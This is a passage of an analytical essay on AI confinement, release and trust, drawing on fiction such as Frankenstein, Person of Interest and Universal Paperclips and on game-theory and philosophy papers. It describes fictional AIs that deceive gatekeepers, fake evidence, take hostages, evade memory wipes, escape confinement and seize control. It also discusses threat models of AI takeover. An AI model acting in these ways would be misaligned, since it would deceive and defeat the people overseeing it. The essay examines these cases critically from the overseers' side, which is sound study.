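Release has to be expected to prevent more harm than it causes. In an example with invented figures, AMELIA has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if M3GAN does nothing, and a 20 per cent chance if Gemma builds M3GAN a body. If a catastrophe caused by M3GAN would be just as bad, Gemma should build the body only if the chance of M3GAN causing one is below 30 per cent.

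That calculation overstates the case for releasing M3GAN, because it compares full release only with doing nothing. Gemma could also have kept using M3GAN in the toy robot. If that alone would have cut AMELIA's chances to 25 per cent, and M3GAN could do no harm in the toy, the body would reduce the risk by only another five percentage points. M3GAN would then have to be at least 95 per cent safe. A machine that wants to get out has good reason not to mention such options, and a frightened gatekeeper may not think of them.

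The two sides of the formula tend to increase together. A machine too weak to hurt anybody is unlikely to defeat AMELIA, and the abilities that would make M3GAN useful in the fight would also make her dangerous if she turned on Gemma afterwards.

The argument changes when the speaker would cause the harm itself, as Colossus does. Giving in can still be right when missiles are already in the air. But the formula leaves out the effect on later demands, and a government that gives in once can expect more of them. A properly confined machine couldn't carry out this kind of threat. Either the threat is empty or the machine can already act outside the box, and the first step is to find out how. A confined machine can still threaten to withhold its help, as Proteus could have done with its work on leukaemia, but that amounts to offering help in exchange for release.

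To use the formula, the gatekeeper needs estimates of *a*, *b* and *h*, and if he relies only on the conversation, they all come from the machine. The machine would describe a terrible enemy whether or not there was one. Caleb has a similar problem with Ava's affection, but the gatekeeper's claim should be easier to check because the enemy is supposed to be out in the world, where other people can look for it. Gemma had heard about AMELIA from the colonel before M3GAN spoke, but she was still wrong about what AMELIA was, because Christian had fooled the colonel's side as well as hers. *h* is even harder to estimate because, as with Ava, the best evidence comes only after release.

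Checking also takes time, and the argument usually comes with a deadline. The poison sacs in Case's blood vessels are dissolving while he thinks, and the party asking for his help set that deadline. Real emergencies have deadlines too, so a deadline doesn't prove deceit, but the gatekeeper should at least ask who set it.

A person can also think they have left the conversation with the AI when they haven't. Case sees through Molly's eyes over an electronic link, and when she finds a murdered girl in the villa, Wintermute alters the picture to give the corpse Linda Lee's face. Case realises what it has done, but only because he already knows that Wintermute plays such tricks. Harris's colleague Walter Gabler does what a careful person should and goes to the house to check on Susan. Proteus generates an image and voice of Susan that assure him she is fine, so he leaves. He later becomes suspicious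 and goes back, and Proteus kills him.

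## Bargains for exile

Proteus and Colossus both planned to keep dealing with people after they got what they asked for. An AI that offers to leave for good seems to ask for much less trust. Victor Frankenstein accepts an offer like this in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), then breaks his word. Some of his reasons for breaking it apply to almost any artificial mind that asks to go into exile.

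### The Creature's offer

Victor builds the Creature out of parts of dead bodies and abandons him as soon as he comes to life. The Creature is an artificial mind, though not a machine. He can't live among people because they run from him or attack him. When he pulls a drowning girl out of a river, a man shoots him. By the time he confronts Victor on a glacier near Chamonix, he has strangled Victor's little brother William and planted the evidence that sent a servant, Justine, to her execution.

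The Creature wants a companion of his own kind, as ugly as he is. In return, he promises that the two of them will go to "the vast wilds of South America", sleep on dried leaves and eat acorns and berries, and that no human being will ever see them again. He says that misery has made him malicious, so a companion would remove the cause of his crimes. He also threatens to ruin Victor's life if Victor refuses, though he says he would rather reason with him.

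Victor objects that someone who longs for human sympathy won't stay in a wilderness. He predicts that the Creature will come back and be hated again, this time with a helper. Victor also suspects that the oath is a trick to get more scope for revenge. The Creature has no evidence on either point, so he swears by the earth and by his maker, and repeats that affection will make him good. Victor gives way, partly out of pity and a sense of what he owes the Creature. He also thinks it would be useless to fight someone who can live in ice caves and climb precipices. They agree that the Creature must leave Europe, and every other place near people, as soon as Victor hands over the female. Victor therefore has to do his whole part first, and he can't undo it afterwards.

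Victor rents a two-room hut on one of the remotest Orkney islands and is well into making the Creature's mate when he starts to consider the consequences. She may be far more malignant than the Creature. He has sworn to keep away from people, but she hasn't, and as a reasoning being she "might refuse to comply with a compact made before her creation". The two may hate each other. She may prefer human men and desert the Creature, leaving him alone again with a new grievance. Even if they do go to South America, they may have children, and their descendants could endanger the human species. Victor decides that he has no right to take that risk for his own peace. He looks up, sees the Creature grinning at the window, and tears the half-made body to pieces.

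The objection about her consent is the best of these, because it doesn't depend on anybody being wicked. The Creature may be honest, but he can't make a promise for someone who doesn't exist yet. Victor could have dealt with some of his other worries by making her unable to bear children, for instance, or by telling the Creature to sail first and wait for her in South America, though he never considers either. But he couldn't get her agreement before making her. An AI that can copy or redesign itself raises the same difficulty, because the minds that have to keep the bargain in twenty years may not be the ones that made it.

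Breaking the bargain also ends badly. The Creature strangles Victor's best friend, then kills his bride on their wedding night, and Victor's father dies of grief. Victor chases him into the Arctic and dies aboard an explorer's ship. The Creature tells the captain that he will go to the far north and burn himself to death, then drifts away on a raft of ice as the novel ends. As with his earlier promise to go away, nobody can check whether he will keep this one.

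### Why both sides can want a deal and not get one

The usual account of this kind of failure comes from Fearon's (1995) paper on wars between states, *Rationalist explanations for war*. Fearon argued that under very broad conditions there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting, because fighting is costly and risky. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give an example in which the two sides are humans and AIs. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect 40 per cent from a war, so both should prefer any division that gives each more than that, which leaves 20 percentage points to share out.

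Fearon thought that only two explanations for war work if the leaders on both sides are rational. Patel's (1999) summary of his paper describes them as private information and the inability to uphold a deal. States know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and they have reason to lie about them. Sometimes a state also can't make a promise that it would still want to keep later, which is the commitment problem the fisherman had with the jinni.

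The problem is worst when power is about to shift. A state that is strong now but expects to be weaker in ten years can't count on its rival to be moderate then, so it may attack while it still can. Victor is in a similar position, except that the bargain itself would cause the shift by giving a second superhuman body to the side whose promise he is relying on. Letting an AI out usually shifts power in the same way, since the AI will be more capable outside the box than it was when it made the promise.

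Victor can't hand over half a companion, but his trouble may still be one of commitment. Powell (2006), another political scientist, argues that when states fight over something they can't divide, such as a holy city, the underlying problem is commitment. The two states could draw lots for the city, which both should prefer to a war, but the loser would then have to accept the result.

A little arithmetic shows how much confidence a gatekeeper needs. Suppose that he gains B if the AI keeps its promise and loses L if it breaks it, that *p* is the probability that it keeps it, and that refusing leaves him where he was. Release is then worth *p* × B − (1 − *p*) × L on average, which is more than nothing only if

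*p* > L / (B + L).

If B is 10 and L is 1,000, *p* has to be above 0.99. A gatekeeper who is 95 per cent sure that the AI is honest should still refuse, because he can expect to gain 9.5 and lose 50. Caleb talked with Ava for a week, and it's hard to see how any number of conversations could have made him 99 per cent sure.

In *Frankenstein*, the gatekeeper also loses something by refusing. If that loss is R, the threshold falls to (L − R) / (B + L), which is just under one half when R is 500. A prisoner who can hurt the gatekeeper can therefore make an otherwise hopeless offer look reasonable without becoming any more honest.

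The AI has to make the same calculation about the humans' promises. After the agreement, the Creature does no harm while he waits, following Victor down the Rhine and across England and Scotland, cold and hungry, and it is Victor who breaks his word. If an AI has to show itself or hand over its work before the humans do their part, and they may delete it afterwards, its own L is close to everything it has. It would then need to be about as sure of the humans as they need to be of it. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI has little legal basis for that confidence, because it is its owner's property, and an owner who promises it a share of the proceeds can break the promise without penalty.

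### Sending it far away

Exile can settle a conflict by separating the two sides. In "Evolution", a 1989 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, a teenager, Wesley, loses control of two microscopic robots, called nanites, that he has altered for a school project. They multiply inside the starship *Enterprise*, feed on its computer and develop a collective intelligence. A visiting scientist, Stubbs, kills many of them with radiation to save his experiment, and the survivors interfere with the air supply and attack him. The ship's android officer, Data, lets the nanites speak through his body, and they tell Captain Picard that they were only looking for raw materials. Stubbs apologises. The nanites have outgrown the ship, so he arranges for them to have a planet of their own.

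Picard gets better evidence than Victor did, because the nanites help to repair the computer while they are still aboard. But they are also still within his reach, so they would have reason to help whatever they intended. Nobody asks what their descendants will want. The nanites have gone from a school project to a civilisation in days, and a planet gives them plenty of room to continue. In the release rule, distance makes L smaller only while the exiles can't travel, and machines that have learned to repair a starship's computer may learn to build a starship.

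Distance can also shift the danger onto other people. Victor makes the Creature swear to avoid all humans, but he doesn't consult the people of South America, where the Creature would go. It isn't clear what distance would mean for a software AI, since a copy can cross the world in seconds. Its exile would have to mean being cut off from every network, which is another form of confinement.

In Egan's (2008) short story *Crystal Nights*, the separation is as complete as it could be. Daniel Cliff, a billionaire, wants an artificial intelligence that will make him godlike before his rivals get there. He sets out to evolve one in a simulated world of crab-like creatures called Phites, which runs on a crystal processor. To push them towards language, he repeatedly starves them, and hundreds of millions of tribes die. When they begin to talk and he finds that they talk about grief, he makes them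 immortal. He has no room for a growing population, so he also stops them having children.

Daniel then appears to one of the Phites, Primo, and says he wants the Phites to learn the physics of the outside world and build a bigger computer, where they can have children again. After that, they are to raise him up and fight beside him in a war he thinks is coming. Primo asks why Daniel didn't wait until he had a machine with enough room, or stop time for the Phites until somebody built one. Daniel replies that he needs them to build it. He ends by asking how Primo can refuse the man who gave him life.

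That speech implies a bargain, since the Phites badly want children and Daniel wants to live for ever. But he treats their help as a debt they already owe him, and he cannot make a promise they could rely on. He can rewrite their bodies or freeze their world whenever he likes, and his software, which his staff call the Thought Police, suppresses ideas he doesn't want to spread. The Phites never reply to the offer. They use the tiny laboratory he has provided to create a new universe, drag their crystals into it and let the opening shrink behind them. The burst of energy burns 60 per cent of Daniel's skin.

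The two sides can no longer reach each other, so neither needs a promise. The Phites didn't need Daniel's consent either, but he might have escaped his burns if they had been on good enough terms to warn him. He learns very little from the experience. In hospital he looks forward to owning a universe himself and thinks he will need some workers in it.

The AIs in the film *Her* (2013) also leave without making a bargain. Theodore, a lonely man, falls in love with Samantha, his computer's operating system. She eventually tells him that she and all the other operating systems are leaving together for a form of existence that doesn't depend on matter. They don't ask permission or promise to stay away, and nobody in the film could have enforced such a promise. The humans lose their companions, and they escape further harm only because the AIs don't want anything that humans have.

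In Becky Chambers's novella *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021), humans and robots agree on an exile, and both sides keep to the agreement. Robots in the factories of the moon Panga become conscious and stop work. The humans invite them to join society as free citizens, but the robots have only known things that people designed, and they want to see the wilderness. Under the Parting Promise, the humans let them go and agree not to seek them out, though the robots may make contact. About two hundred years later, a robot called Mosscap walks up to a travelling monk and asks what people need.

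Mosscap inherited the Parting Promise. The robots let themselves wear out, and others build new robots from the parts, so the promise has passed to machines that didn't exist when their predecessors agreed to it. The humans who made it are dead as well. Victor feared that his second creature would reject a compact made before she existed, but Chambers imagines one that generations on both sides are content to keep. The promise is easy to keep because neither side would gain much by breaking it. The robots don't want the cities, and the humans have learned to manage without robot labour. The robots also aren't much stronger than the humans, so the novella doesn't show what would happen if they were.

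### Holding something the other side values

A hostage can be anything valuable that one side will lose if it breaks its promise. The Creature uses Victor's family as hostages, but this fails. When he says he will be with Victor on his wedding night, Victor assumes the Creature means to kill him, so the threat doesn't lead him to protect Elizabeth. Once the Creature kills her, he loses his hold over Victor, who has hardly anything left to lose and spends the rest of his life hunting him.

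In "Ship in a Bottle", a 1993 episode of *The Next Generation*, the AI takes hostages to make the humans keep an old promise. Professor Moriarty, Sherlock Holmes's enemy, is a character in the ship's holodeck, a room that produces solid simulations. He became conscious by accident in an earlier episode. Captain Picard stored his program and promised to look for a way to let him live outside, but four years later nobody has found one. When a crewman accidentally wakes him, Moriarty traps Picard and two others in a simulation of the ship, where he appears to walk out of the holodeck by willpower. Picard gives his command codes to what he thinks is the ship's computer, and Moriarty uses them to take over the real *Enterprise*. He demands a way out for himself and the Countess, another holodeck character, whom he loves.

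Once Picard realises he is in a simulation, he plays the same trick on Moriarty. He sets up another simulation in which Moriarty and the Countess seem to arrive on the real ship. Moriarty asks for a shuttle, gives back control of the *Enterprise* and flies away with her to explore the galaxy. The crew transfer the program to a small cube with enough memory to give the couple a lifetime of adventures.

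This solution is kind, and it nearly eliminates the danger to the crew however little they trust Moriarty. But it gives him no security. He and the Countess depend on someone keeping the cube powered and intact, and they can't object to how it is treated because they don't know it exists. The trick would also be hard to repeat, because another character in Moriarty's position who had heard about it would be foolish to release his hostages based on anything he saw.

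A weak party will have difficulty keeping a hostage from a strong one. Salib and Goldstein briefly suggest a "dead hand", an automatic system that would destroy resources valuable to AIs if they ever overthrew humanity. The name comes from a Russian system that could reportedly launch nuclear weapons after the country's leaders were dead. To deter a very capable AI, the system would have to threaten something the AI couldn't replace, and the AI would have to be unable to find and disable the system first. M3GAN's body, for example, was replaceable: after Gemma destroyed it, a copy of M3GAN turned up on her computer. People would also have to live with a machine that was built for large-scale destruction and could go off by mistake.

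### Asking a state for protection

People who don't trust each other usually rely on a third party stronger than either of them. The jinni and the fisherman relied on God, and most people rely on courts. In Mamoru Oshii's animated film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), an AI tries to use the law this way. Section 6, a secretive government branch, built a program called the Puppet Master for espionage, and it became conscious while moving around the world's networks. Section 6 drives it into an artificial body to trap it, but it escapes and ends up in the hands of Section 9, a rival security unit. There it announces that it is a living, thinking being and demands political asylum.

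An official from Section 6 tells the Puppet Master that it is only a program built to preserve itself. It replies that the same could be said of DNA. Section 6's agents burst in and steal its body before anyone rules on its request for asylum. The Puppet Master eventually escapes by merging its mind with that of Motoko Kusanagi, a Section 9 officer.

Asylum normally means that one state protects a person from another. The Puppet Master is asking for protection from the state that built it, and no other government is present. The request still makes sense, because the Puppet Master can't trust Section 6's promises and would do better with an authority that could make Section 6 keep them. The problem would be harder if the Puppet Master were stronger than the government, because a court could grant it asylum on condition that it behaved well but couldn't enforce the condition.

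### Giving AI legal rights

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, have made the most detailed case that law could still make peace between humans and powerful AIs credible. They put a draft online in August 2024, and the Virginia Law Review published the article in 2026. They consider AIs that are at least as capable as people, can plan over long periods, and have goals that differ somewhat from ours. They leave open whether these AIs would be conscious, since their aim is to keep humans safe.

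Salib and Goldstein start with a prisoner's dilemma. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. Whatever the other side does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack. The numbers are only illustrative, and Salib and Goldstein say other assumptions would give different games.

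One response is to promise the AIs that nobody will delete them. In the model, humans would still make the AIs work for them but would have to treat them less harshly. The AIs would get 1,500 by obeying, compared with 1,000 from a war, and the humans would get 3,500, compared with 3,000 from leaving the AIs alone. But this arrangement is fragile. If a successful attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, the humans can't give the AIs more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. Such a right is also purely a burden on the humans, so the AIs should expect them to withdraw it one day, especially if the humans see the AIs growing stronger and want to strike before it is too late.

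This is a problem for negotiated exile, because a promise to leave an AI alone in its wilderness grants much the same kind of right. The promise gives the humans peace, but no continuing benefit that they would lose by breaking it.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them, as companies can. A contract not to attack each other would be worthless, since after a successful attack there might be no court left and nobody to bring the case. But courts can enforce small bargains. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for some computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each exchange is worth only 3 to each side, but exchanges can continue, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Keeping the peace is then in each side's own interest, even if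 neither has promised to do so.

They support this with evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. The research on trade and war between countries is more mixed. One survey they cite counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite.

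The figure of 1,667 depends on both sides caring as much about the last exchange as about the first, or on being certain that they will reach it. Salib and Goldstein write that taking impatience into account would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but this is true only if the impatience is slight. If each exchange is worth 1 per cent less to a party than the one before, all the exchanges it could ever make add up to 300, which is too little to outweigh 5,000. The discount has to be below 0.06 per cent per exchange for the total to exceed 5,000. That may be realistic if an AI makes thousands of trades a day, but not if it expects the humans to change the law next year.

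The argument also needs the trading to have no foreseeable end. If both sides know when it will stop, then near the end the remaining exchanges will be worth less than an attack. Each side would want to strike first, and knowing this would make both want to strike even earlier. So it matters whether people will always have something to sell. Many commentators expect human labour to lose all its value. Salib and Goldstein admit that this could happen, and that their scheme would then protect no one.

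They think it may take much longer than people suppose, because of comparative advantage. An AI might be better than people at maintaining its own servers and still pay them to do it, if it could use the time for something more valuable. This is sound economics, but the wage might not be enough to live on. People need food, land and energy, and an AI might get more out of the same resources by building another copy of itself. Horses could still pull a plough after tractors arrived, but for most farmers the work was no longer worth the cost of the feed.

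Another objection is that AIs with property would get rich and could spend the money on weapons or on making themselves smarter. To address this, Salib and Goldstein would give an AI rights only on the condition that it not use its wealth to become more dangerous. They would also deny it any right to improve itself, to keep its activities private, or to reproduce. An AI can copy itself as easily as a person copies a file, so AIs could soon outnumber humans. The same fear of offspring led Victor to tear up his second creature. These limits would work only while humans could still detect and punish a breach.

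Realists about international law would doubt that any of this makes a difference. They hold that states obey treaties only when it suits them, because no higher authority can make them, and the same might be true of humans and AIs. Salib and Goldstein answer that AI companies, judges and police are bound by law, and that a judge today wouldn't enforce an AI's contract, however sensible enforcing it might be. They add that trade doesn't entirely remove the temptation to fight. In their final model, peace is the better outcome for both sides, but a side that expects an attack should still attack first. Legal rights would give each side a public sign that the other meant to trade.

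Salib and Goldstein concede that this would not restrain a much stronger AI. If it could defeat humanity easily and without risk, and do every job better with no limit on its time, it would have nothing to lose by attacking and nothing to gain from trade. They think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to reach that point, since even one that was sure to win might lose much of what it wanted in the fighting. Until then, they would keep the peace by giving both sides reasons to keep dealing with each other. An AI that asks for exile is proposing to end those dealings, so their argument implies that a gatekeeper should be more comfortable with one that wants to stay and trade.

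## Trust and faith as things machines are said to lack

The peace Salib and Goldstein describe depends on humans and AIs both seeing that they gain by continuing to trade, which a machine could presumably work out. In many stories, though, a machine can calculate almost anything, yet a human tells it that it will never understand trust. If that were true, it would be a problem for gatekeepers too, because a prisoner that couldn't take anyone's word would refuse every bargain that relied on a human promise.

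### The wink in *I, Robot*

In Alex Proyas's film *I, Robot* (2004), Del Spooner, a detective who hates robots, winks at his lieutenant on his way to question a robot called Sonny about the death of its designer, Alfred Lanning. When Sonny asks what the wink means, Spooner says that Sonny wouldn't understand and that it is "a human thing, a sign of trust" (quoted in Brayton, 2008, *The Post-White Imaginary in Alex Proyas's I, Robot*). When Sonny says he has had dreams, Spooner replies that people and even dogs have dreams, but "you are just a machine". Hartley connects this line with the old question of whether there is a ghost in the machine.

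Spooner dislikes robots because, after a car crash, one pulled him out of a river and left a young girl to drown. It had put his chance of survival at 45 per cent and hers at 11. Time's *ROBOT* (2007), a short profile of Sonny, quotes Spooner's verdict on the choice: "A human being would've known that." He means that a person would have tried to save the girl. The robot's figures may have been right, though, and it didn't misplace its trust in anybody. In Spooner's view, it cared about the wrong thing. He doesn't separate the several things he thinks robots lack, and trust is only one of them.

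The wink comes back near the end, when Sonny seems to have joined VIKI, the robot company's central computer, which has decided to protect humanity by taking away its freedom. Sonny seizes Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, and then winks at Spooner. In RetroZap's account, the wink makes Spooner realise that he can trust this particular robot.

Sonny's wink at Spooner is easy to fake, and he learned it from Spooner himself. It is still better evidence of good faith than most of what Ava told Caleb, because she needed Caleb's help, while Sonny already has a gun and a hostage. He would gain little by fooling Spooner at that point if he were really on VIKI's side, and if he isn't, he risks VIKI noticing the wink.

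Spooner was also wrong when he said in the interrogation room that Sonny can't understand trust, though he could hardly have known it. VIKI had been holding Lanning captive in his own laboratory, and Lanning made Sonny promise to kill him so that a suspicious death would bring Spooner into the building. Sonny had already kept that promise on trust, apparently without knowing what it was for, because he thought of Lanning as his father. The first prisoner who needs help in this film is therefore a human, and he gets his message out by relying on a robot's word.

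Brayton's article on race also explains where some of this convention comes from. European writers long associated white men with reason and order, and everyone else with passion. Brayton reads the pale, precise robots as an image of this whiteness, and the black detective as their emotional opposite. Calvin starts the film nearly as cold as the machines, but she later spares Sonny because destroying him didn't feel right, and Spooner teases her about her feelings. People were dividing one another into the rational and the emotional long before robots existed, so the division is weak evidence of what a machine could do.

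### TARS's settings

The robots in Christopher Nolan's *Interstellar* (2014) have personality traits set by number. One of them, the slab-shaped TARS, travels with a crew looking for a planet to replace the dying Earth. The screenwriter Jonathan Nolan told Lang (2014), in *Q&A*, that the robots were meant to be good company, like fellow Marines, with "variable levels of honesty". TARS's honesty is set at 90 per cent, and it tells Cooper, the pilot, that complete honesty isn't ideal with "emotional beings". Cooper adopts the same figure when he talks to his colleague Amelia Brand, according to Montages Magazine's *Christopher Nolan’s Interstellar, plan B* (2017).

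Cooper learns TARS's honesty setting by asking TARS, so he relies on its honesty to find out how honest it is. Even if the figure is right, he can't tell from it which tenth of what he hears to doubt.

The film never gives TARS's trust a number, and the "trust setting" that fans often mention comes from a joke. The crew wake a stranded astronaut, Dr Mann, whom everyone calls the best of them. He has faked the data about his planet so that someone will rescue him, and he now steals a shuttle to take over the main ship. Another robot, CASE, tells Cooper that Mann can't dock on autopilot because TARS has disabled it. Delighted, Cooper asks what TARS's trust setting is. "Lower than yours, apparently," TARS replies, according to the TV Tropes transcription. Mann tries to dock by hand, fails to get a seal, opens the hatch anyway and dies.

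Philosophers usually describe trust as a three-place relation, in which one party trusts another to do some particular thing. In *Interstellar*, the robot TARS trusts Cooper, but not Mann, with the ship. A single trust dial couldn't make that distinction, because a setting low enough to lock out Mann would have locked out Cooper as well.

The two great liars in *Interstellar* are human, though the film is sometimes remembered as being about what humans have and robots don't. Christopher Nolan partly supported that reading when he told Lang that the mission needs people for their intuition and adaptability, which come from a survival instinct "which a robot can't have". Mann has plenty of survival instinct, and it makes him a liar and a murderer. Mind Matters (2024) dismisses his earlier speech about instinct as an excuse for what he did. The other liar, Amelia's father, has pretended for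 decades that he can save the people left on Earth. The robot CASE could have cut the end off the message that exposes him, but passes it on in full. The robots' one failing is that TARS suspects Mann and tells none of the humans, who might otherwise have taken more care around him.

### A stock of trust

Frank Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017) represents trust as a number. The player is an AI that makes paperclips. It earns a point of trust whenever its total output passes a certain mark, and each point lets it add a processor or some memory. It can earn more by curing cancer or male baldness, or buy trust with cash gifts to its supervisors. Once it has 100 points, it can spend them all on releasing a fleet of hypnotic drones, described in the game as "a new era of trust". After that, nobody is left to supervise it, and it starts turning the Earth and then the universe into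 paperclips.

The points measure the humans' trust in the AI. The AI trusts nobody and treats their trust as a resource. Each decision the supervisors make is fairly sensible, since they give a little more power to a machine that has done well with what it had. But its record covers only the period when it had more to gain by pleasing them. They have no information, even from the cure for cancer, about how it will act once it has enough power.

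Later the AI faces the same difficulty when it has to trust others. It sends out probes that copy themselves, and it has to decide how much to trust each one, which limits how capable it can make them. Some of the copies drift away from wanting paperclips and go to war with it. After the AI has beaten them and used up nearly all matter, they offer it exile in a new universe if it leaves them what remains of this one. The player can accept and start again, or refuse and use up the rest.

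### Robots with religion

In Isaac Asimov's "Reason", a 1941 story included in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), a robot arrives by calculation at a religion, which a machine that can only calculate shouldn't have. Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, run a space station that beams solar energy to Earth. They assemble the robot, QT-1 or Cutie, to take over from them, and tell it where it came from, but it doesn't believe them. Like Descartes, Cutie starts by reasoning that it exists because it thinks. It adds that no being can make another better than itself, and that humans can't have made it because they are soft, weak and unconscious for hours every day. It concludes that its creator is the station's energy converter, which everyone on board serves, and calls it the Master.

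The engineers build another robot in front of Cutie to prove that people can do it. Cutie answers that they have only put together parts that the Master made, and that the Master supplied the books on board to keep simple minds happy. Powell realises that no demonstration will work, because "you can prove anything you want by coldly logical reason" if you choose the right assumptions. The other robots now worship the Master too, and they keep the two men out of the control room as an electron storm approaches. If the beam wanders, it will burn a populated part of the Earth. Cutie holds it steady because he believes the Master wants certain needles to stay level on certain dials.

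Powell then decides that Cutie's beliefs don't matter. He has seen how it performs in the worst conditions it is likely to face, and he is content to rely on it. Cutie shows no trust in the engineers, though it is rather fond of them. It would be a poor partner in a bargain, since it thinks they are wrong about everything, including the existence of the planet they want it to protect.

The Cylons in the television series *Battlestar Galactica* (2004) have a more familiar kind of faith. Humans built these machines, which later rebelled, and some look exactly like people. Most of the humans worship many gods, while the Cylons believe in one who loves them. In the episode "Flesh and Bone", a Cylon called Leoben says he has hidden a nuclear bomb somewhere in the human fleet. Starbuck, a pilot, has him tortured for hours, and he talks to her about God. President Roslin stops the torture and promises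 him safety if he tells the truth. He tells her there is no bomb, and she has him thrown out of an airlock.

Roslin has some reason to fear Leoben, but she doesn't seem to think a promise to a machine counts as a promise. Starbuck isn't so sure, and she prays for him afterwards in case he had a soul.

Another Cylon, Sharon, changes sides and marries a human. In the third season, Admiral Adama makes her an officer and sends her to steal some launch keys on a planet the Cylons have occupied. There are many identical copies of her, so she can walk about without attracting attention, but Adama would also find it hard to get her back if she deserted. On the way out she meets a Cylon who tells her that her baby, whom the humans have reported dead, is alive. Sharon answers that Adama wouldn't lie to her, shoots the other Cylon in the legs and leaves with the keys. The Cylon was right about the baby,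 whose death Roslin had faked.

### Finch and the Machine

Leoben dies because he believes a human's promise, and Sharon's trust keeps her from her child. *Person of Interest* (2011–2016) shows the opposite case over five seasons, as a man who has good reason not to trust a machine gradually comes to trust it.

Harold Finch, a programmer, builds the Machine for the American government after the attacks of September 2001. It watches everyone through cameras and telephones and picks out people who are about to be involved in a killing. Flashbacks show that one earlier version added code to itself and lied to Finch about it, while another tried to get out through his laptop and then tried to suffocate him. He destroyed dozens of versions before he had one he thought he could use. Even then, he let it give its users only a person's identity number and made it erase its memories every night.

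The Machine got around the second rule by setting up a company, printing out its memories before each deletion, and paying office staff to type them back in the next day. The staff did not know what they were typing. Finch comes to see this as something a person might do if somebody were wiping their mind every night, though he could reasonably have taken it as one more deception.

At the end of the second season, the Machine frees itself, and Finch finds that it has already moved its hardware out of the government site. Nobody can now make it do anything, but it keeps sending him the Social Security numbers of people in danger. Like Caleb with Ava, Finch could find out how the machine would act when free only by losing control of it first.

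Finch remains wary after that. When the Machine wants his team to kill a politician who is about to authorise a more dangerous rival AI, Samaritan, he refuses. In the last season, he restores the Machine from a compressed copy, and it has to judge him for itself. After going through its records, it treats him as a threat, partly because he killed its earlier versions, and he has to give it the context that the records leave out. Later, Finch releases a virus that will destroy Samaritan and may destroy the Machine too, and the Machine doesn't obstruct him, although it could have.

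### Can a machine trust?

Whether Sonny, Sharon and the Machine really trust anyone depends on what trust is. Three influential accounts of it give different answers about machines.

The political scientist Russell Hardin, in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), treats trust as a judgement about another person's interests. I trust you to do something if I think you have reason to take my interests into account, usually because you want our relationship to continue. Hardin calls this encapsulated interest, because your interests then include some of mine. Wanting the same thing isn't enough. Two drivers both want to avoid a collision, but neither has to care about the other's interests.

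On this account, the claim that a machine can calculate but can't trust is false, because trust results from a kind of calculation. TARS correctly judged that Mann's interests did not include the crew's. To trust, a machine does need interests of its own that somebody else could take into account. But any machine with a goal seems to have those, at least in the minimal sense that people can help or hinder it, so even the paperclip maker could trust a supplier of wire.

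Critics say that Hardin describes prediction rather than trust. If an employer treats his staff well only because he wants them as customers at his other business, they can rely on him without trusting him much. Hardin's account still gives a reason against exile, as Salib and Goldstein's argument did. It also implies that the fisherman relied on the jinni without trusting him, since the jinni did not want to keep dealing with the fisherman and vanished as soon as he had paid him.

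Annette Baier's "Trust and Antitrust" (1986) starts from a different case, a baby who trusts its parents long before it can judge anyone's incentives. For Baier, trusting someone means relying on their goodwill and giving them the power to harm something you care about. This gives some support to the convention that machines lack trust, because it shows that a being could be excellent at judging incentives and still not trust. But it doesn't show that a machine couldn't do both. The machine would need something it cares about and some ability to tell goodwill from fear or self-interest.

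Machines are said to lack trust and faith, and this is true of a chess program, which can predict its opponent's next ten moves but doesn't care if it predicts them wrongly. But Sharon, in *Battlestar Galactica*, trusts Adama with her life and explains her confidence by what sort of man he is. Nearly all the machines in these stories care about something, so the people who tell them they can't trust are usually wrong about them.

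Baier also proposed a test for whether a trusting relationship is decent. The relationship fails if either side relies on something in the other that would weaken if the other knew about it. Ava relied on Caleb's loneliness, and he would have been much less willing to help her if she had told him so. Finch relies on the Machine's concern for people, and the Machine relies on his scruples. They could tell each other this without weakening either.

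The convention that machines lack trust is strongest on Richard Holton's account in "Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe" (1994). Holton imagines a drama class in which one person stands in a circle with closed eyes and falls, leaving the others to catch them. The person falling can decide to trust the others without being convinced that they will. Holton counts this as trust because the person relies on the others from what he calls the participant stance, which means being ready to feel betrayed if nobody catches them and grateful if somebody does.

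A machine that merely lowered its estimate of someone who let it down wouldn't trust in Holton's sense, however good its estimates were. To refute the convention here, a machine would have to be capable of resentment or something close to it. Such machines are common enough in fiction, but in "Robbie", the first story in Asimov's collection, it is the human who feels this way towards the robot. A little girl, Gloria, loses her lead in a game of hide-and-seek and shouts, "You promised you wouldn't run until I found you." She takes the participant stance towards Robbie without thinking about it, and he slows down and lets her win. She trusts him, though this leaves open whether he is the sort of thing that can break a promise.

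A gatekeeper may have no reason to want a machine that can trust in this way. Frankenstein's Creature took Victor's broken promise as a betrayal and killed in response. After the same broken promise, a machine without resentment would only have become harder to bargain with. A machine could also fail Holton's test for trusting and still be perfectly reliable, as Cutie is with the beam.

Holton's account also allows a gatekeeper to trust a prisoner he has doubts about. In one of his examples, a shopkeeper learns that a new employee has a conviction for petty theft but decides to trust him with the till anyway, as a way of treating him as trustworthy. This may even make the employee more honest. It is a generous policy when the shopkeeper can lose at most a day's takings.

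### When to stop looking for evidence

A gatekeeper who wants more than a decision to trust will keep looking for evidence. In "Can It Be Rational to Have Faith?" (2012), the philosopher Lara Buchak says that faith involves a willingness to act without looking for more. On her definition, someone has faith in a claim, as expressed by an act, if the act is a risk that turns out well only when the claim is true and they would rather commit to the act now than look at further evidence first. For example, someone with faith in a friend's honesty lends the friend money without asking around.

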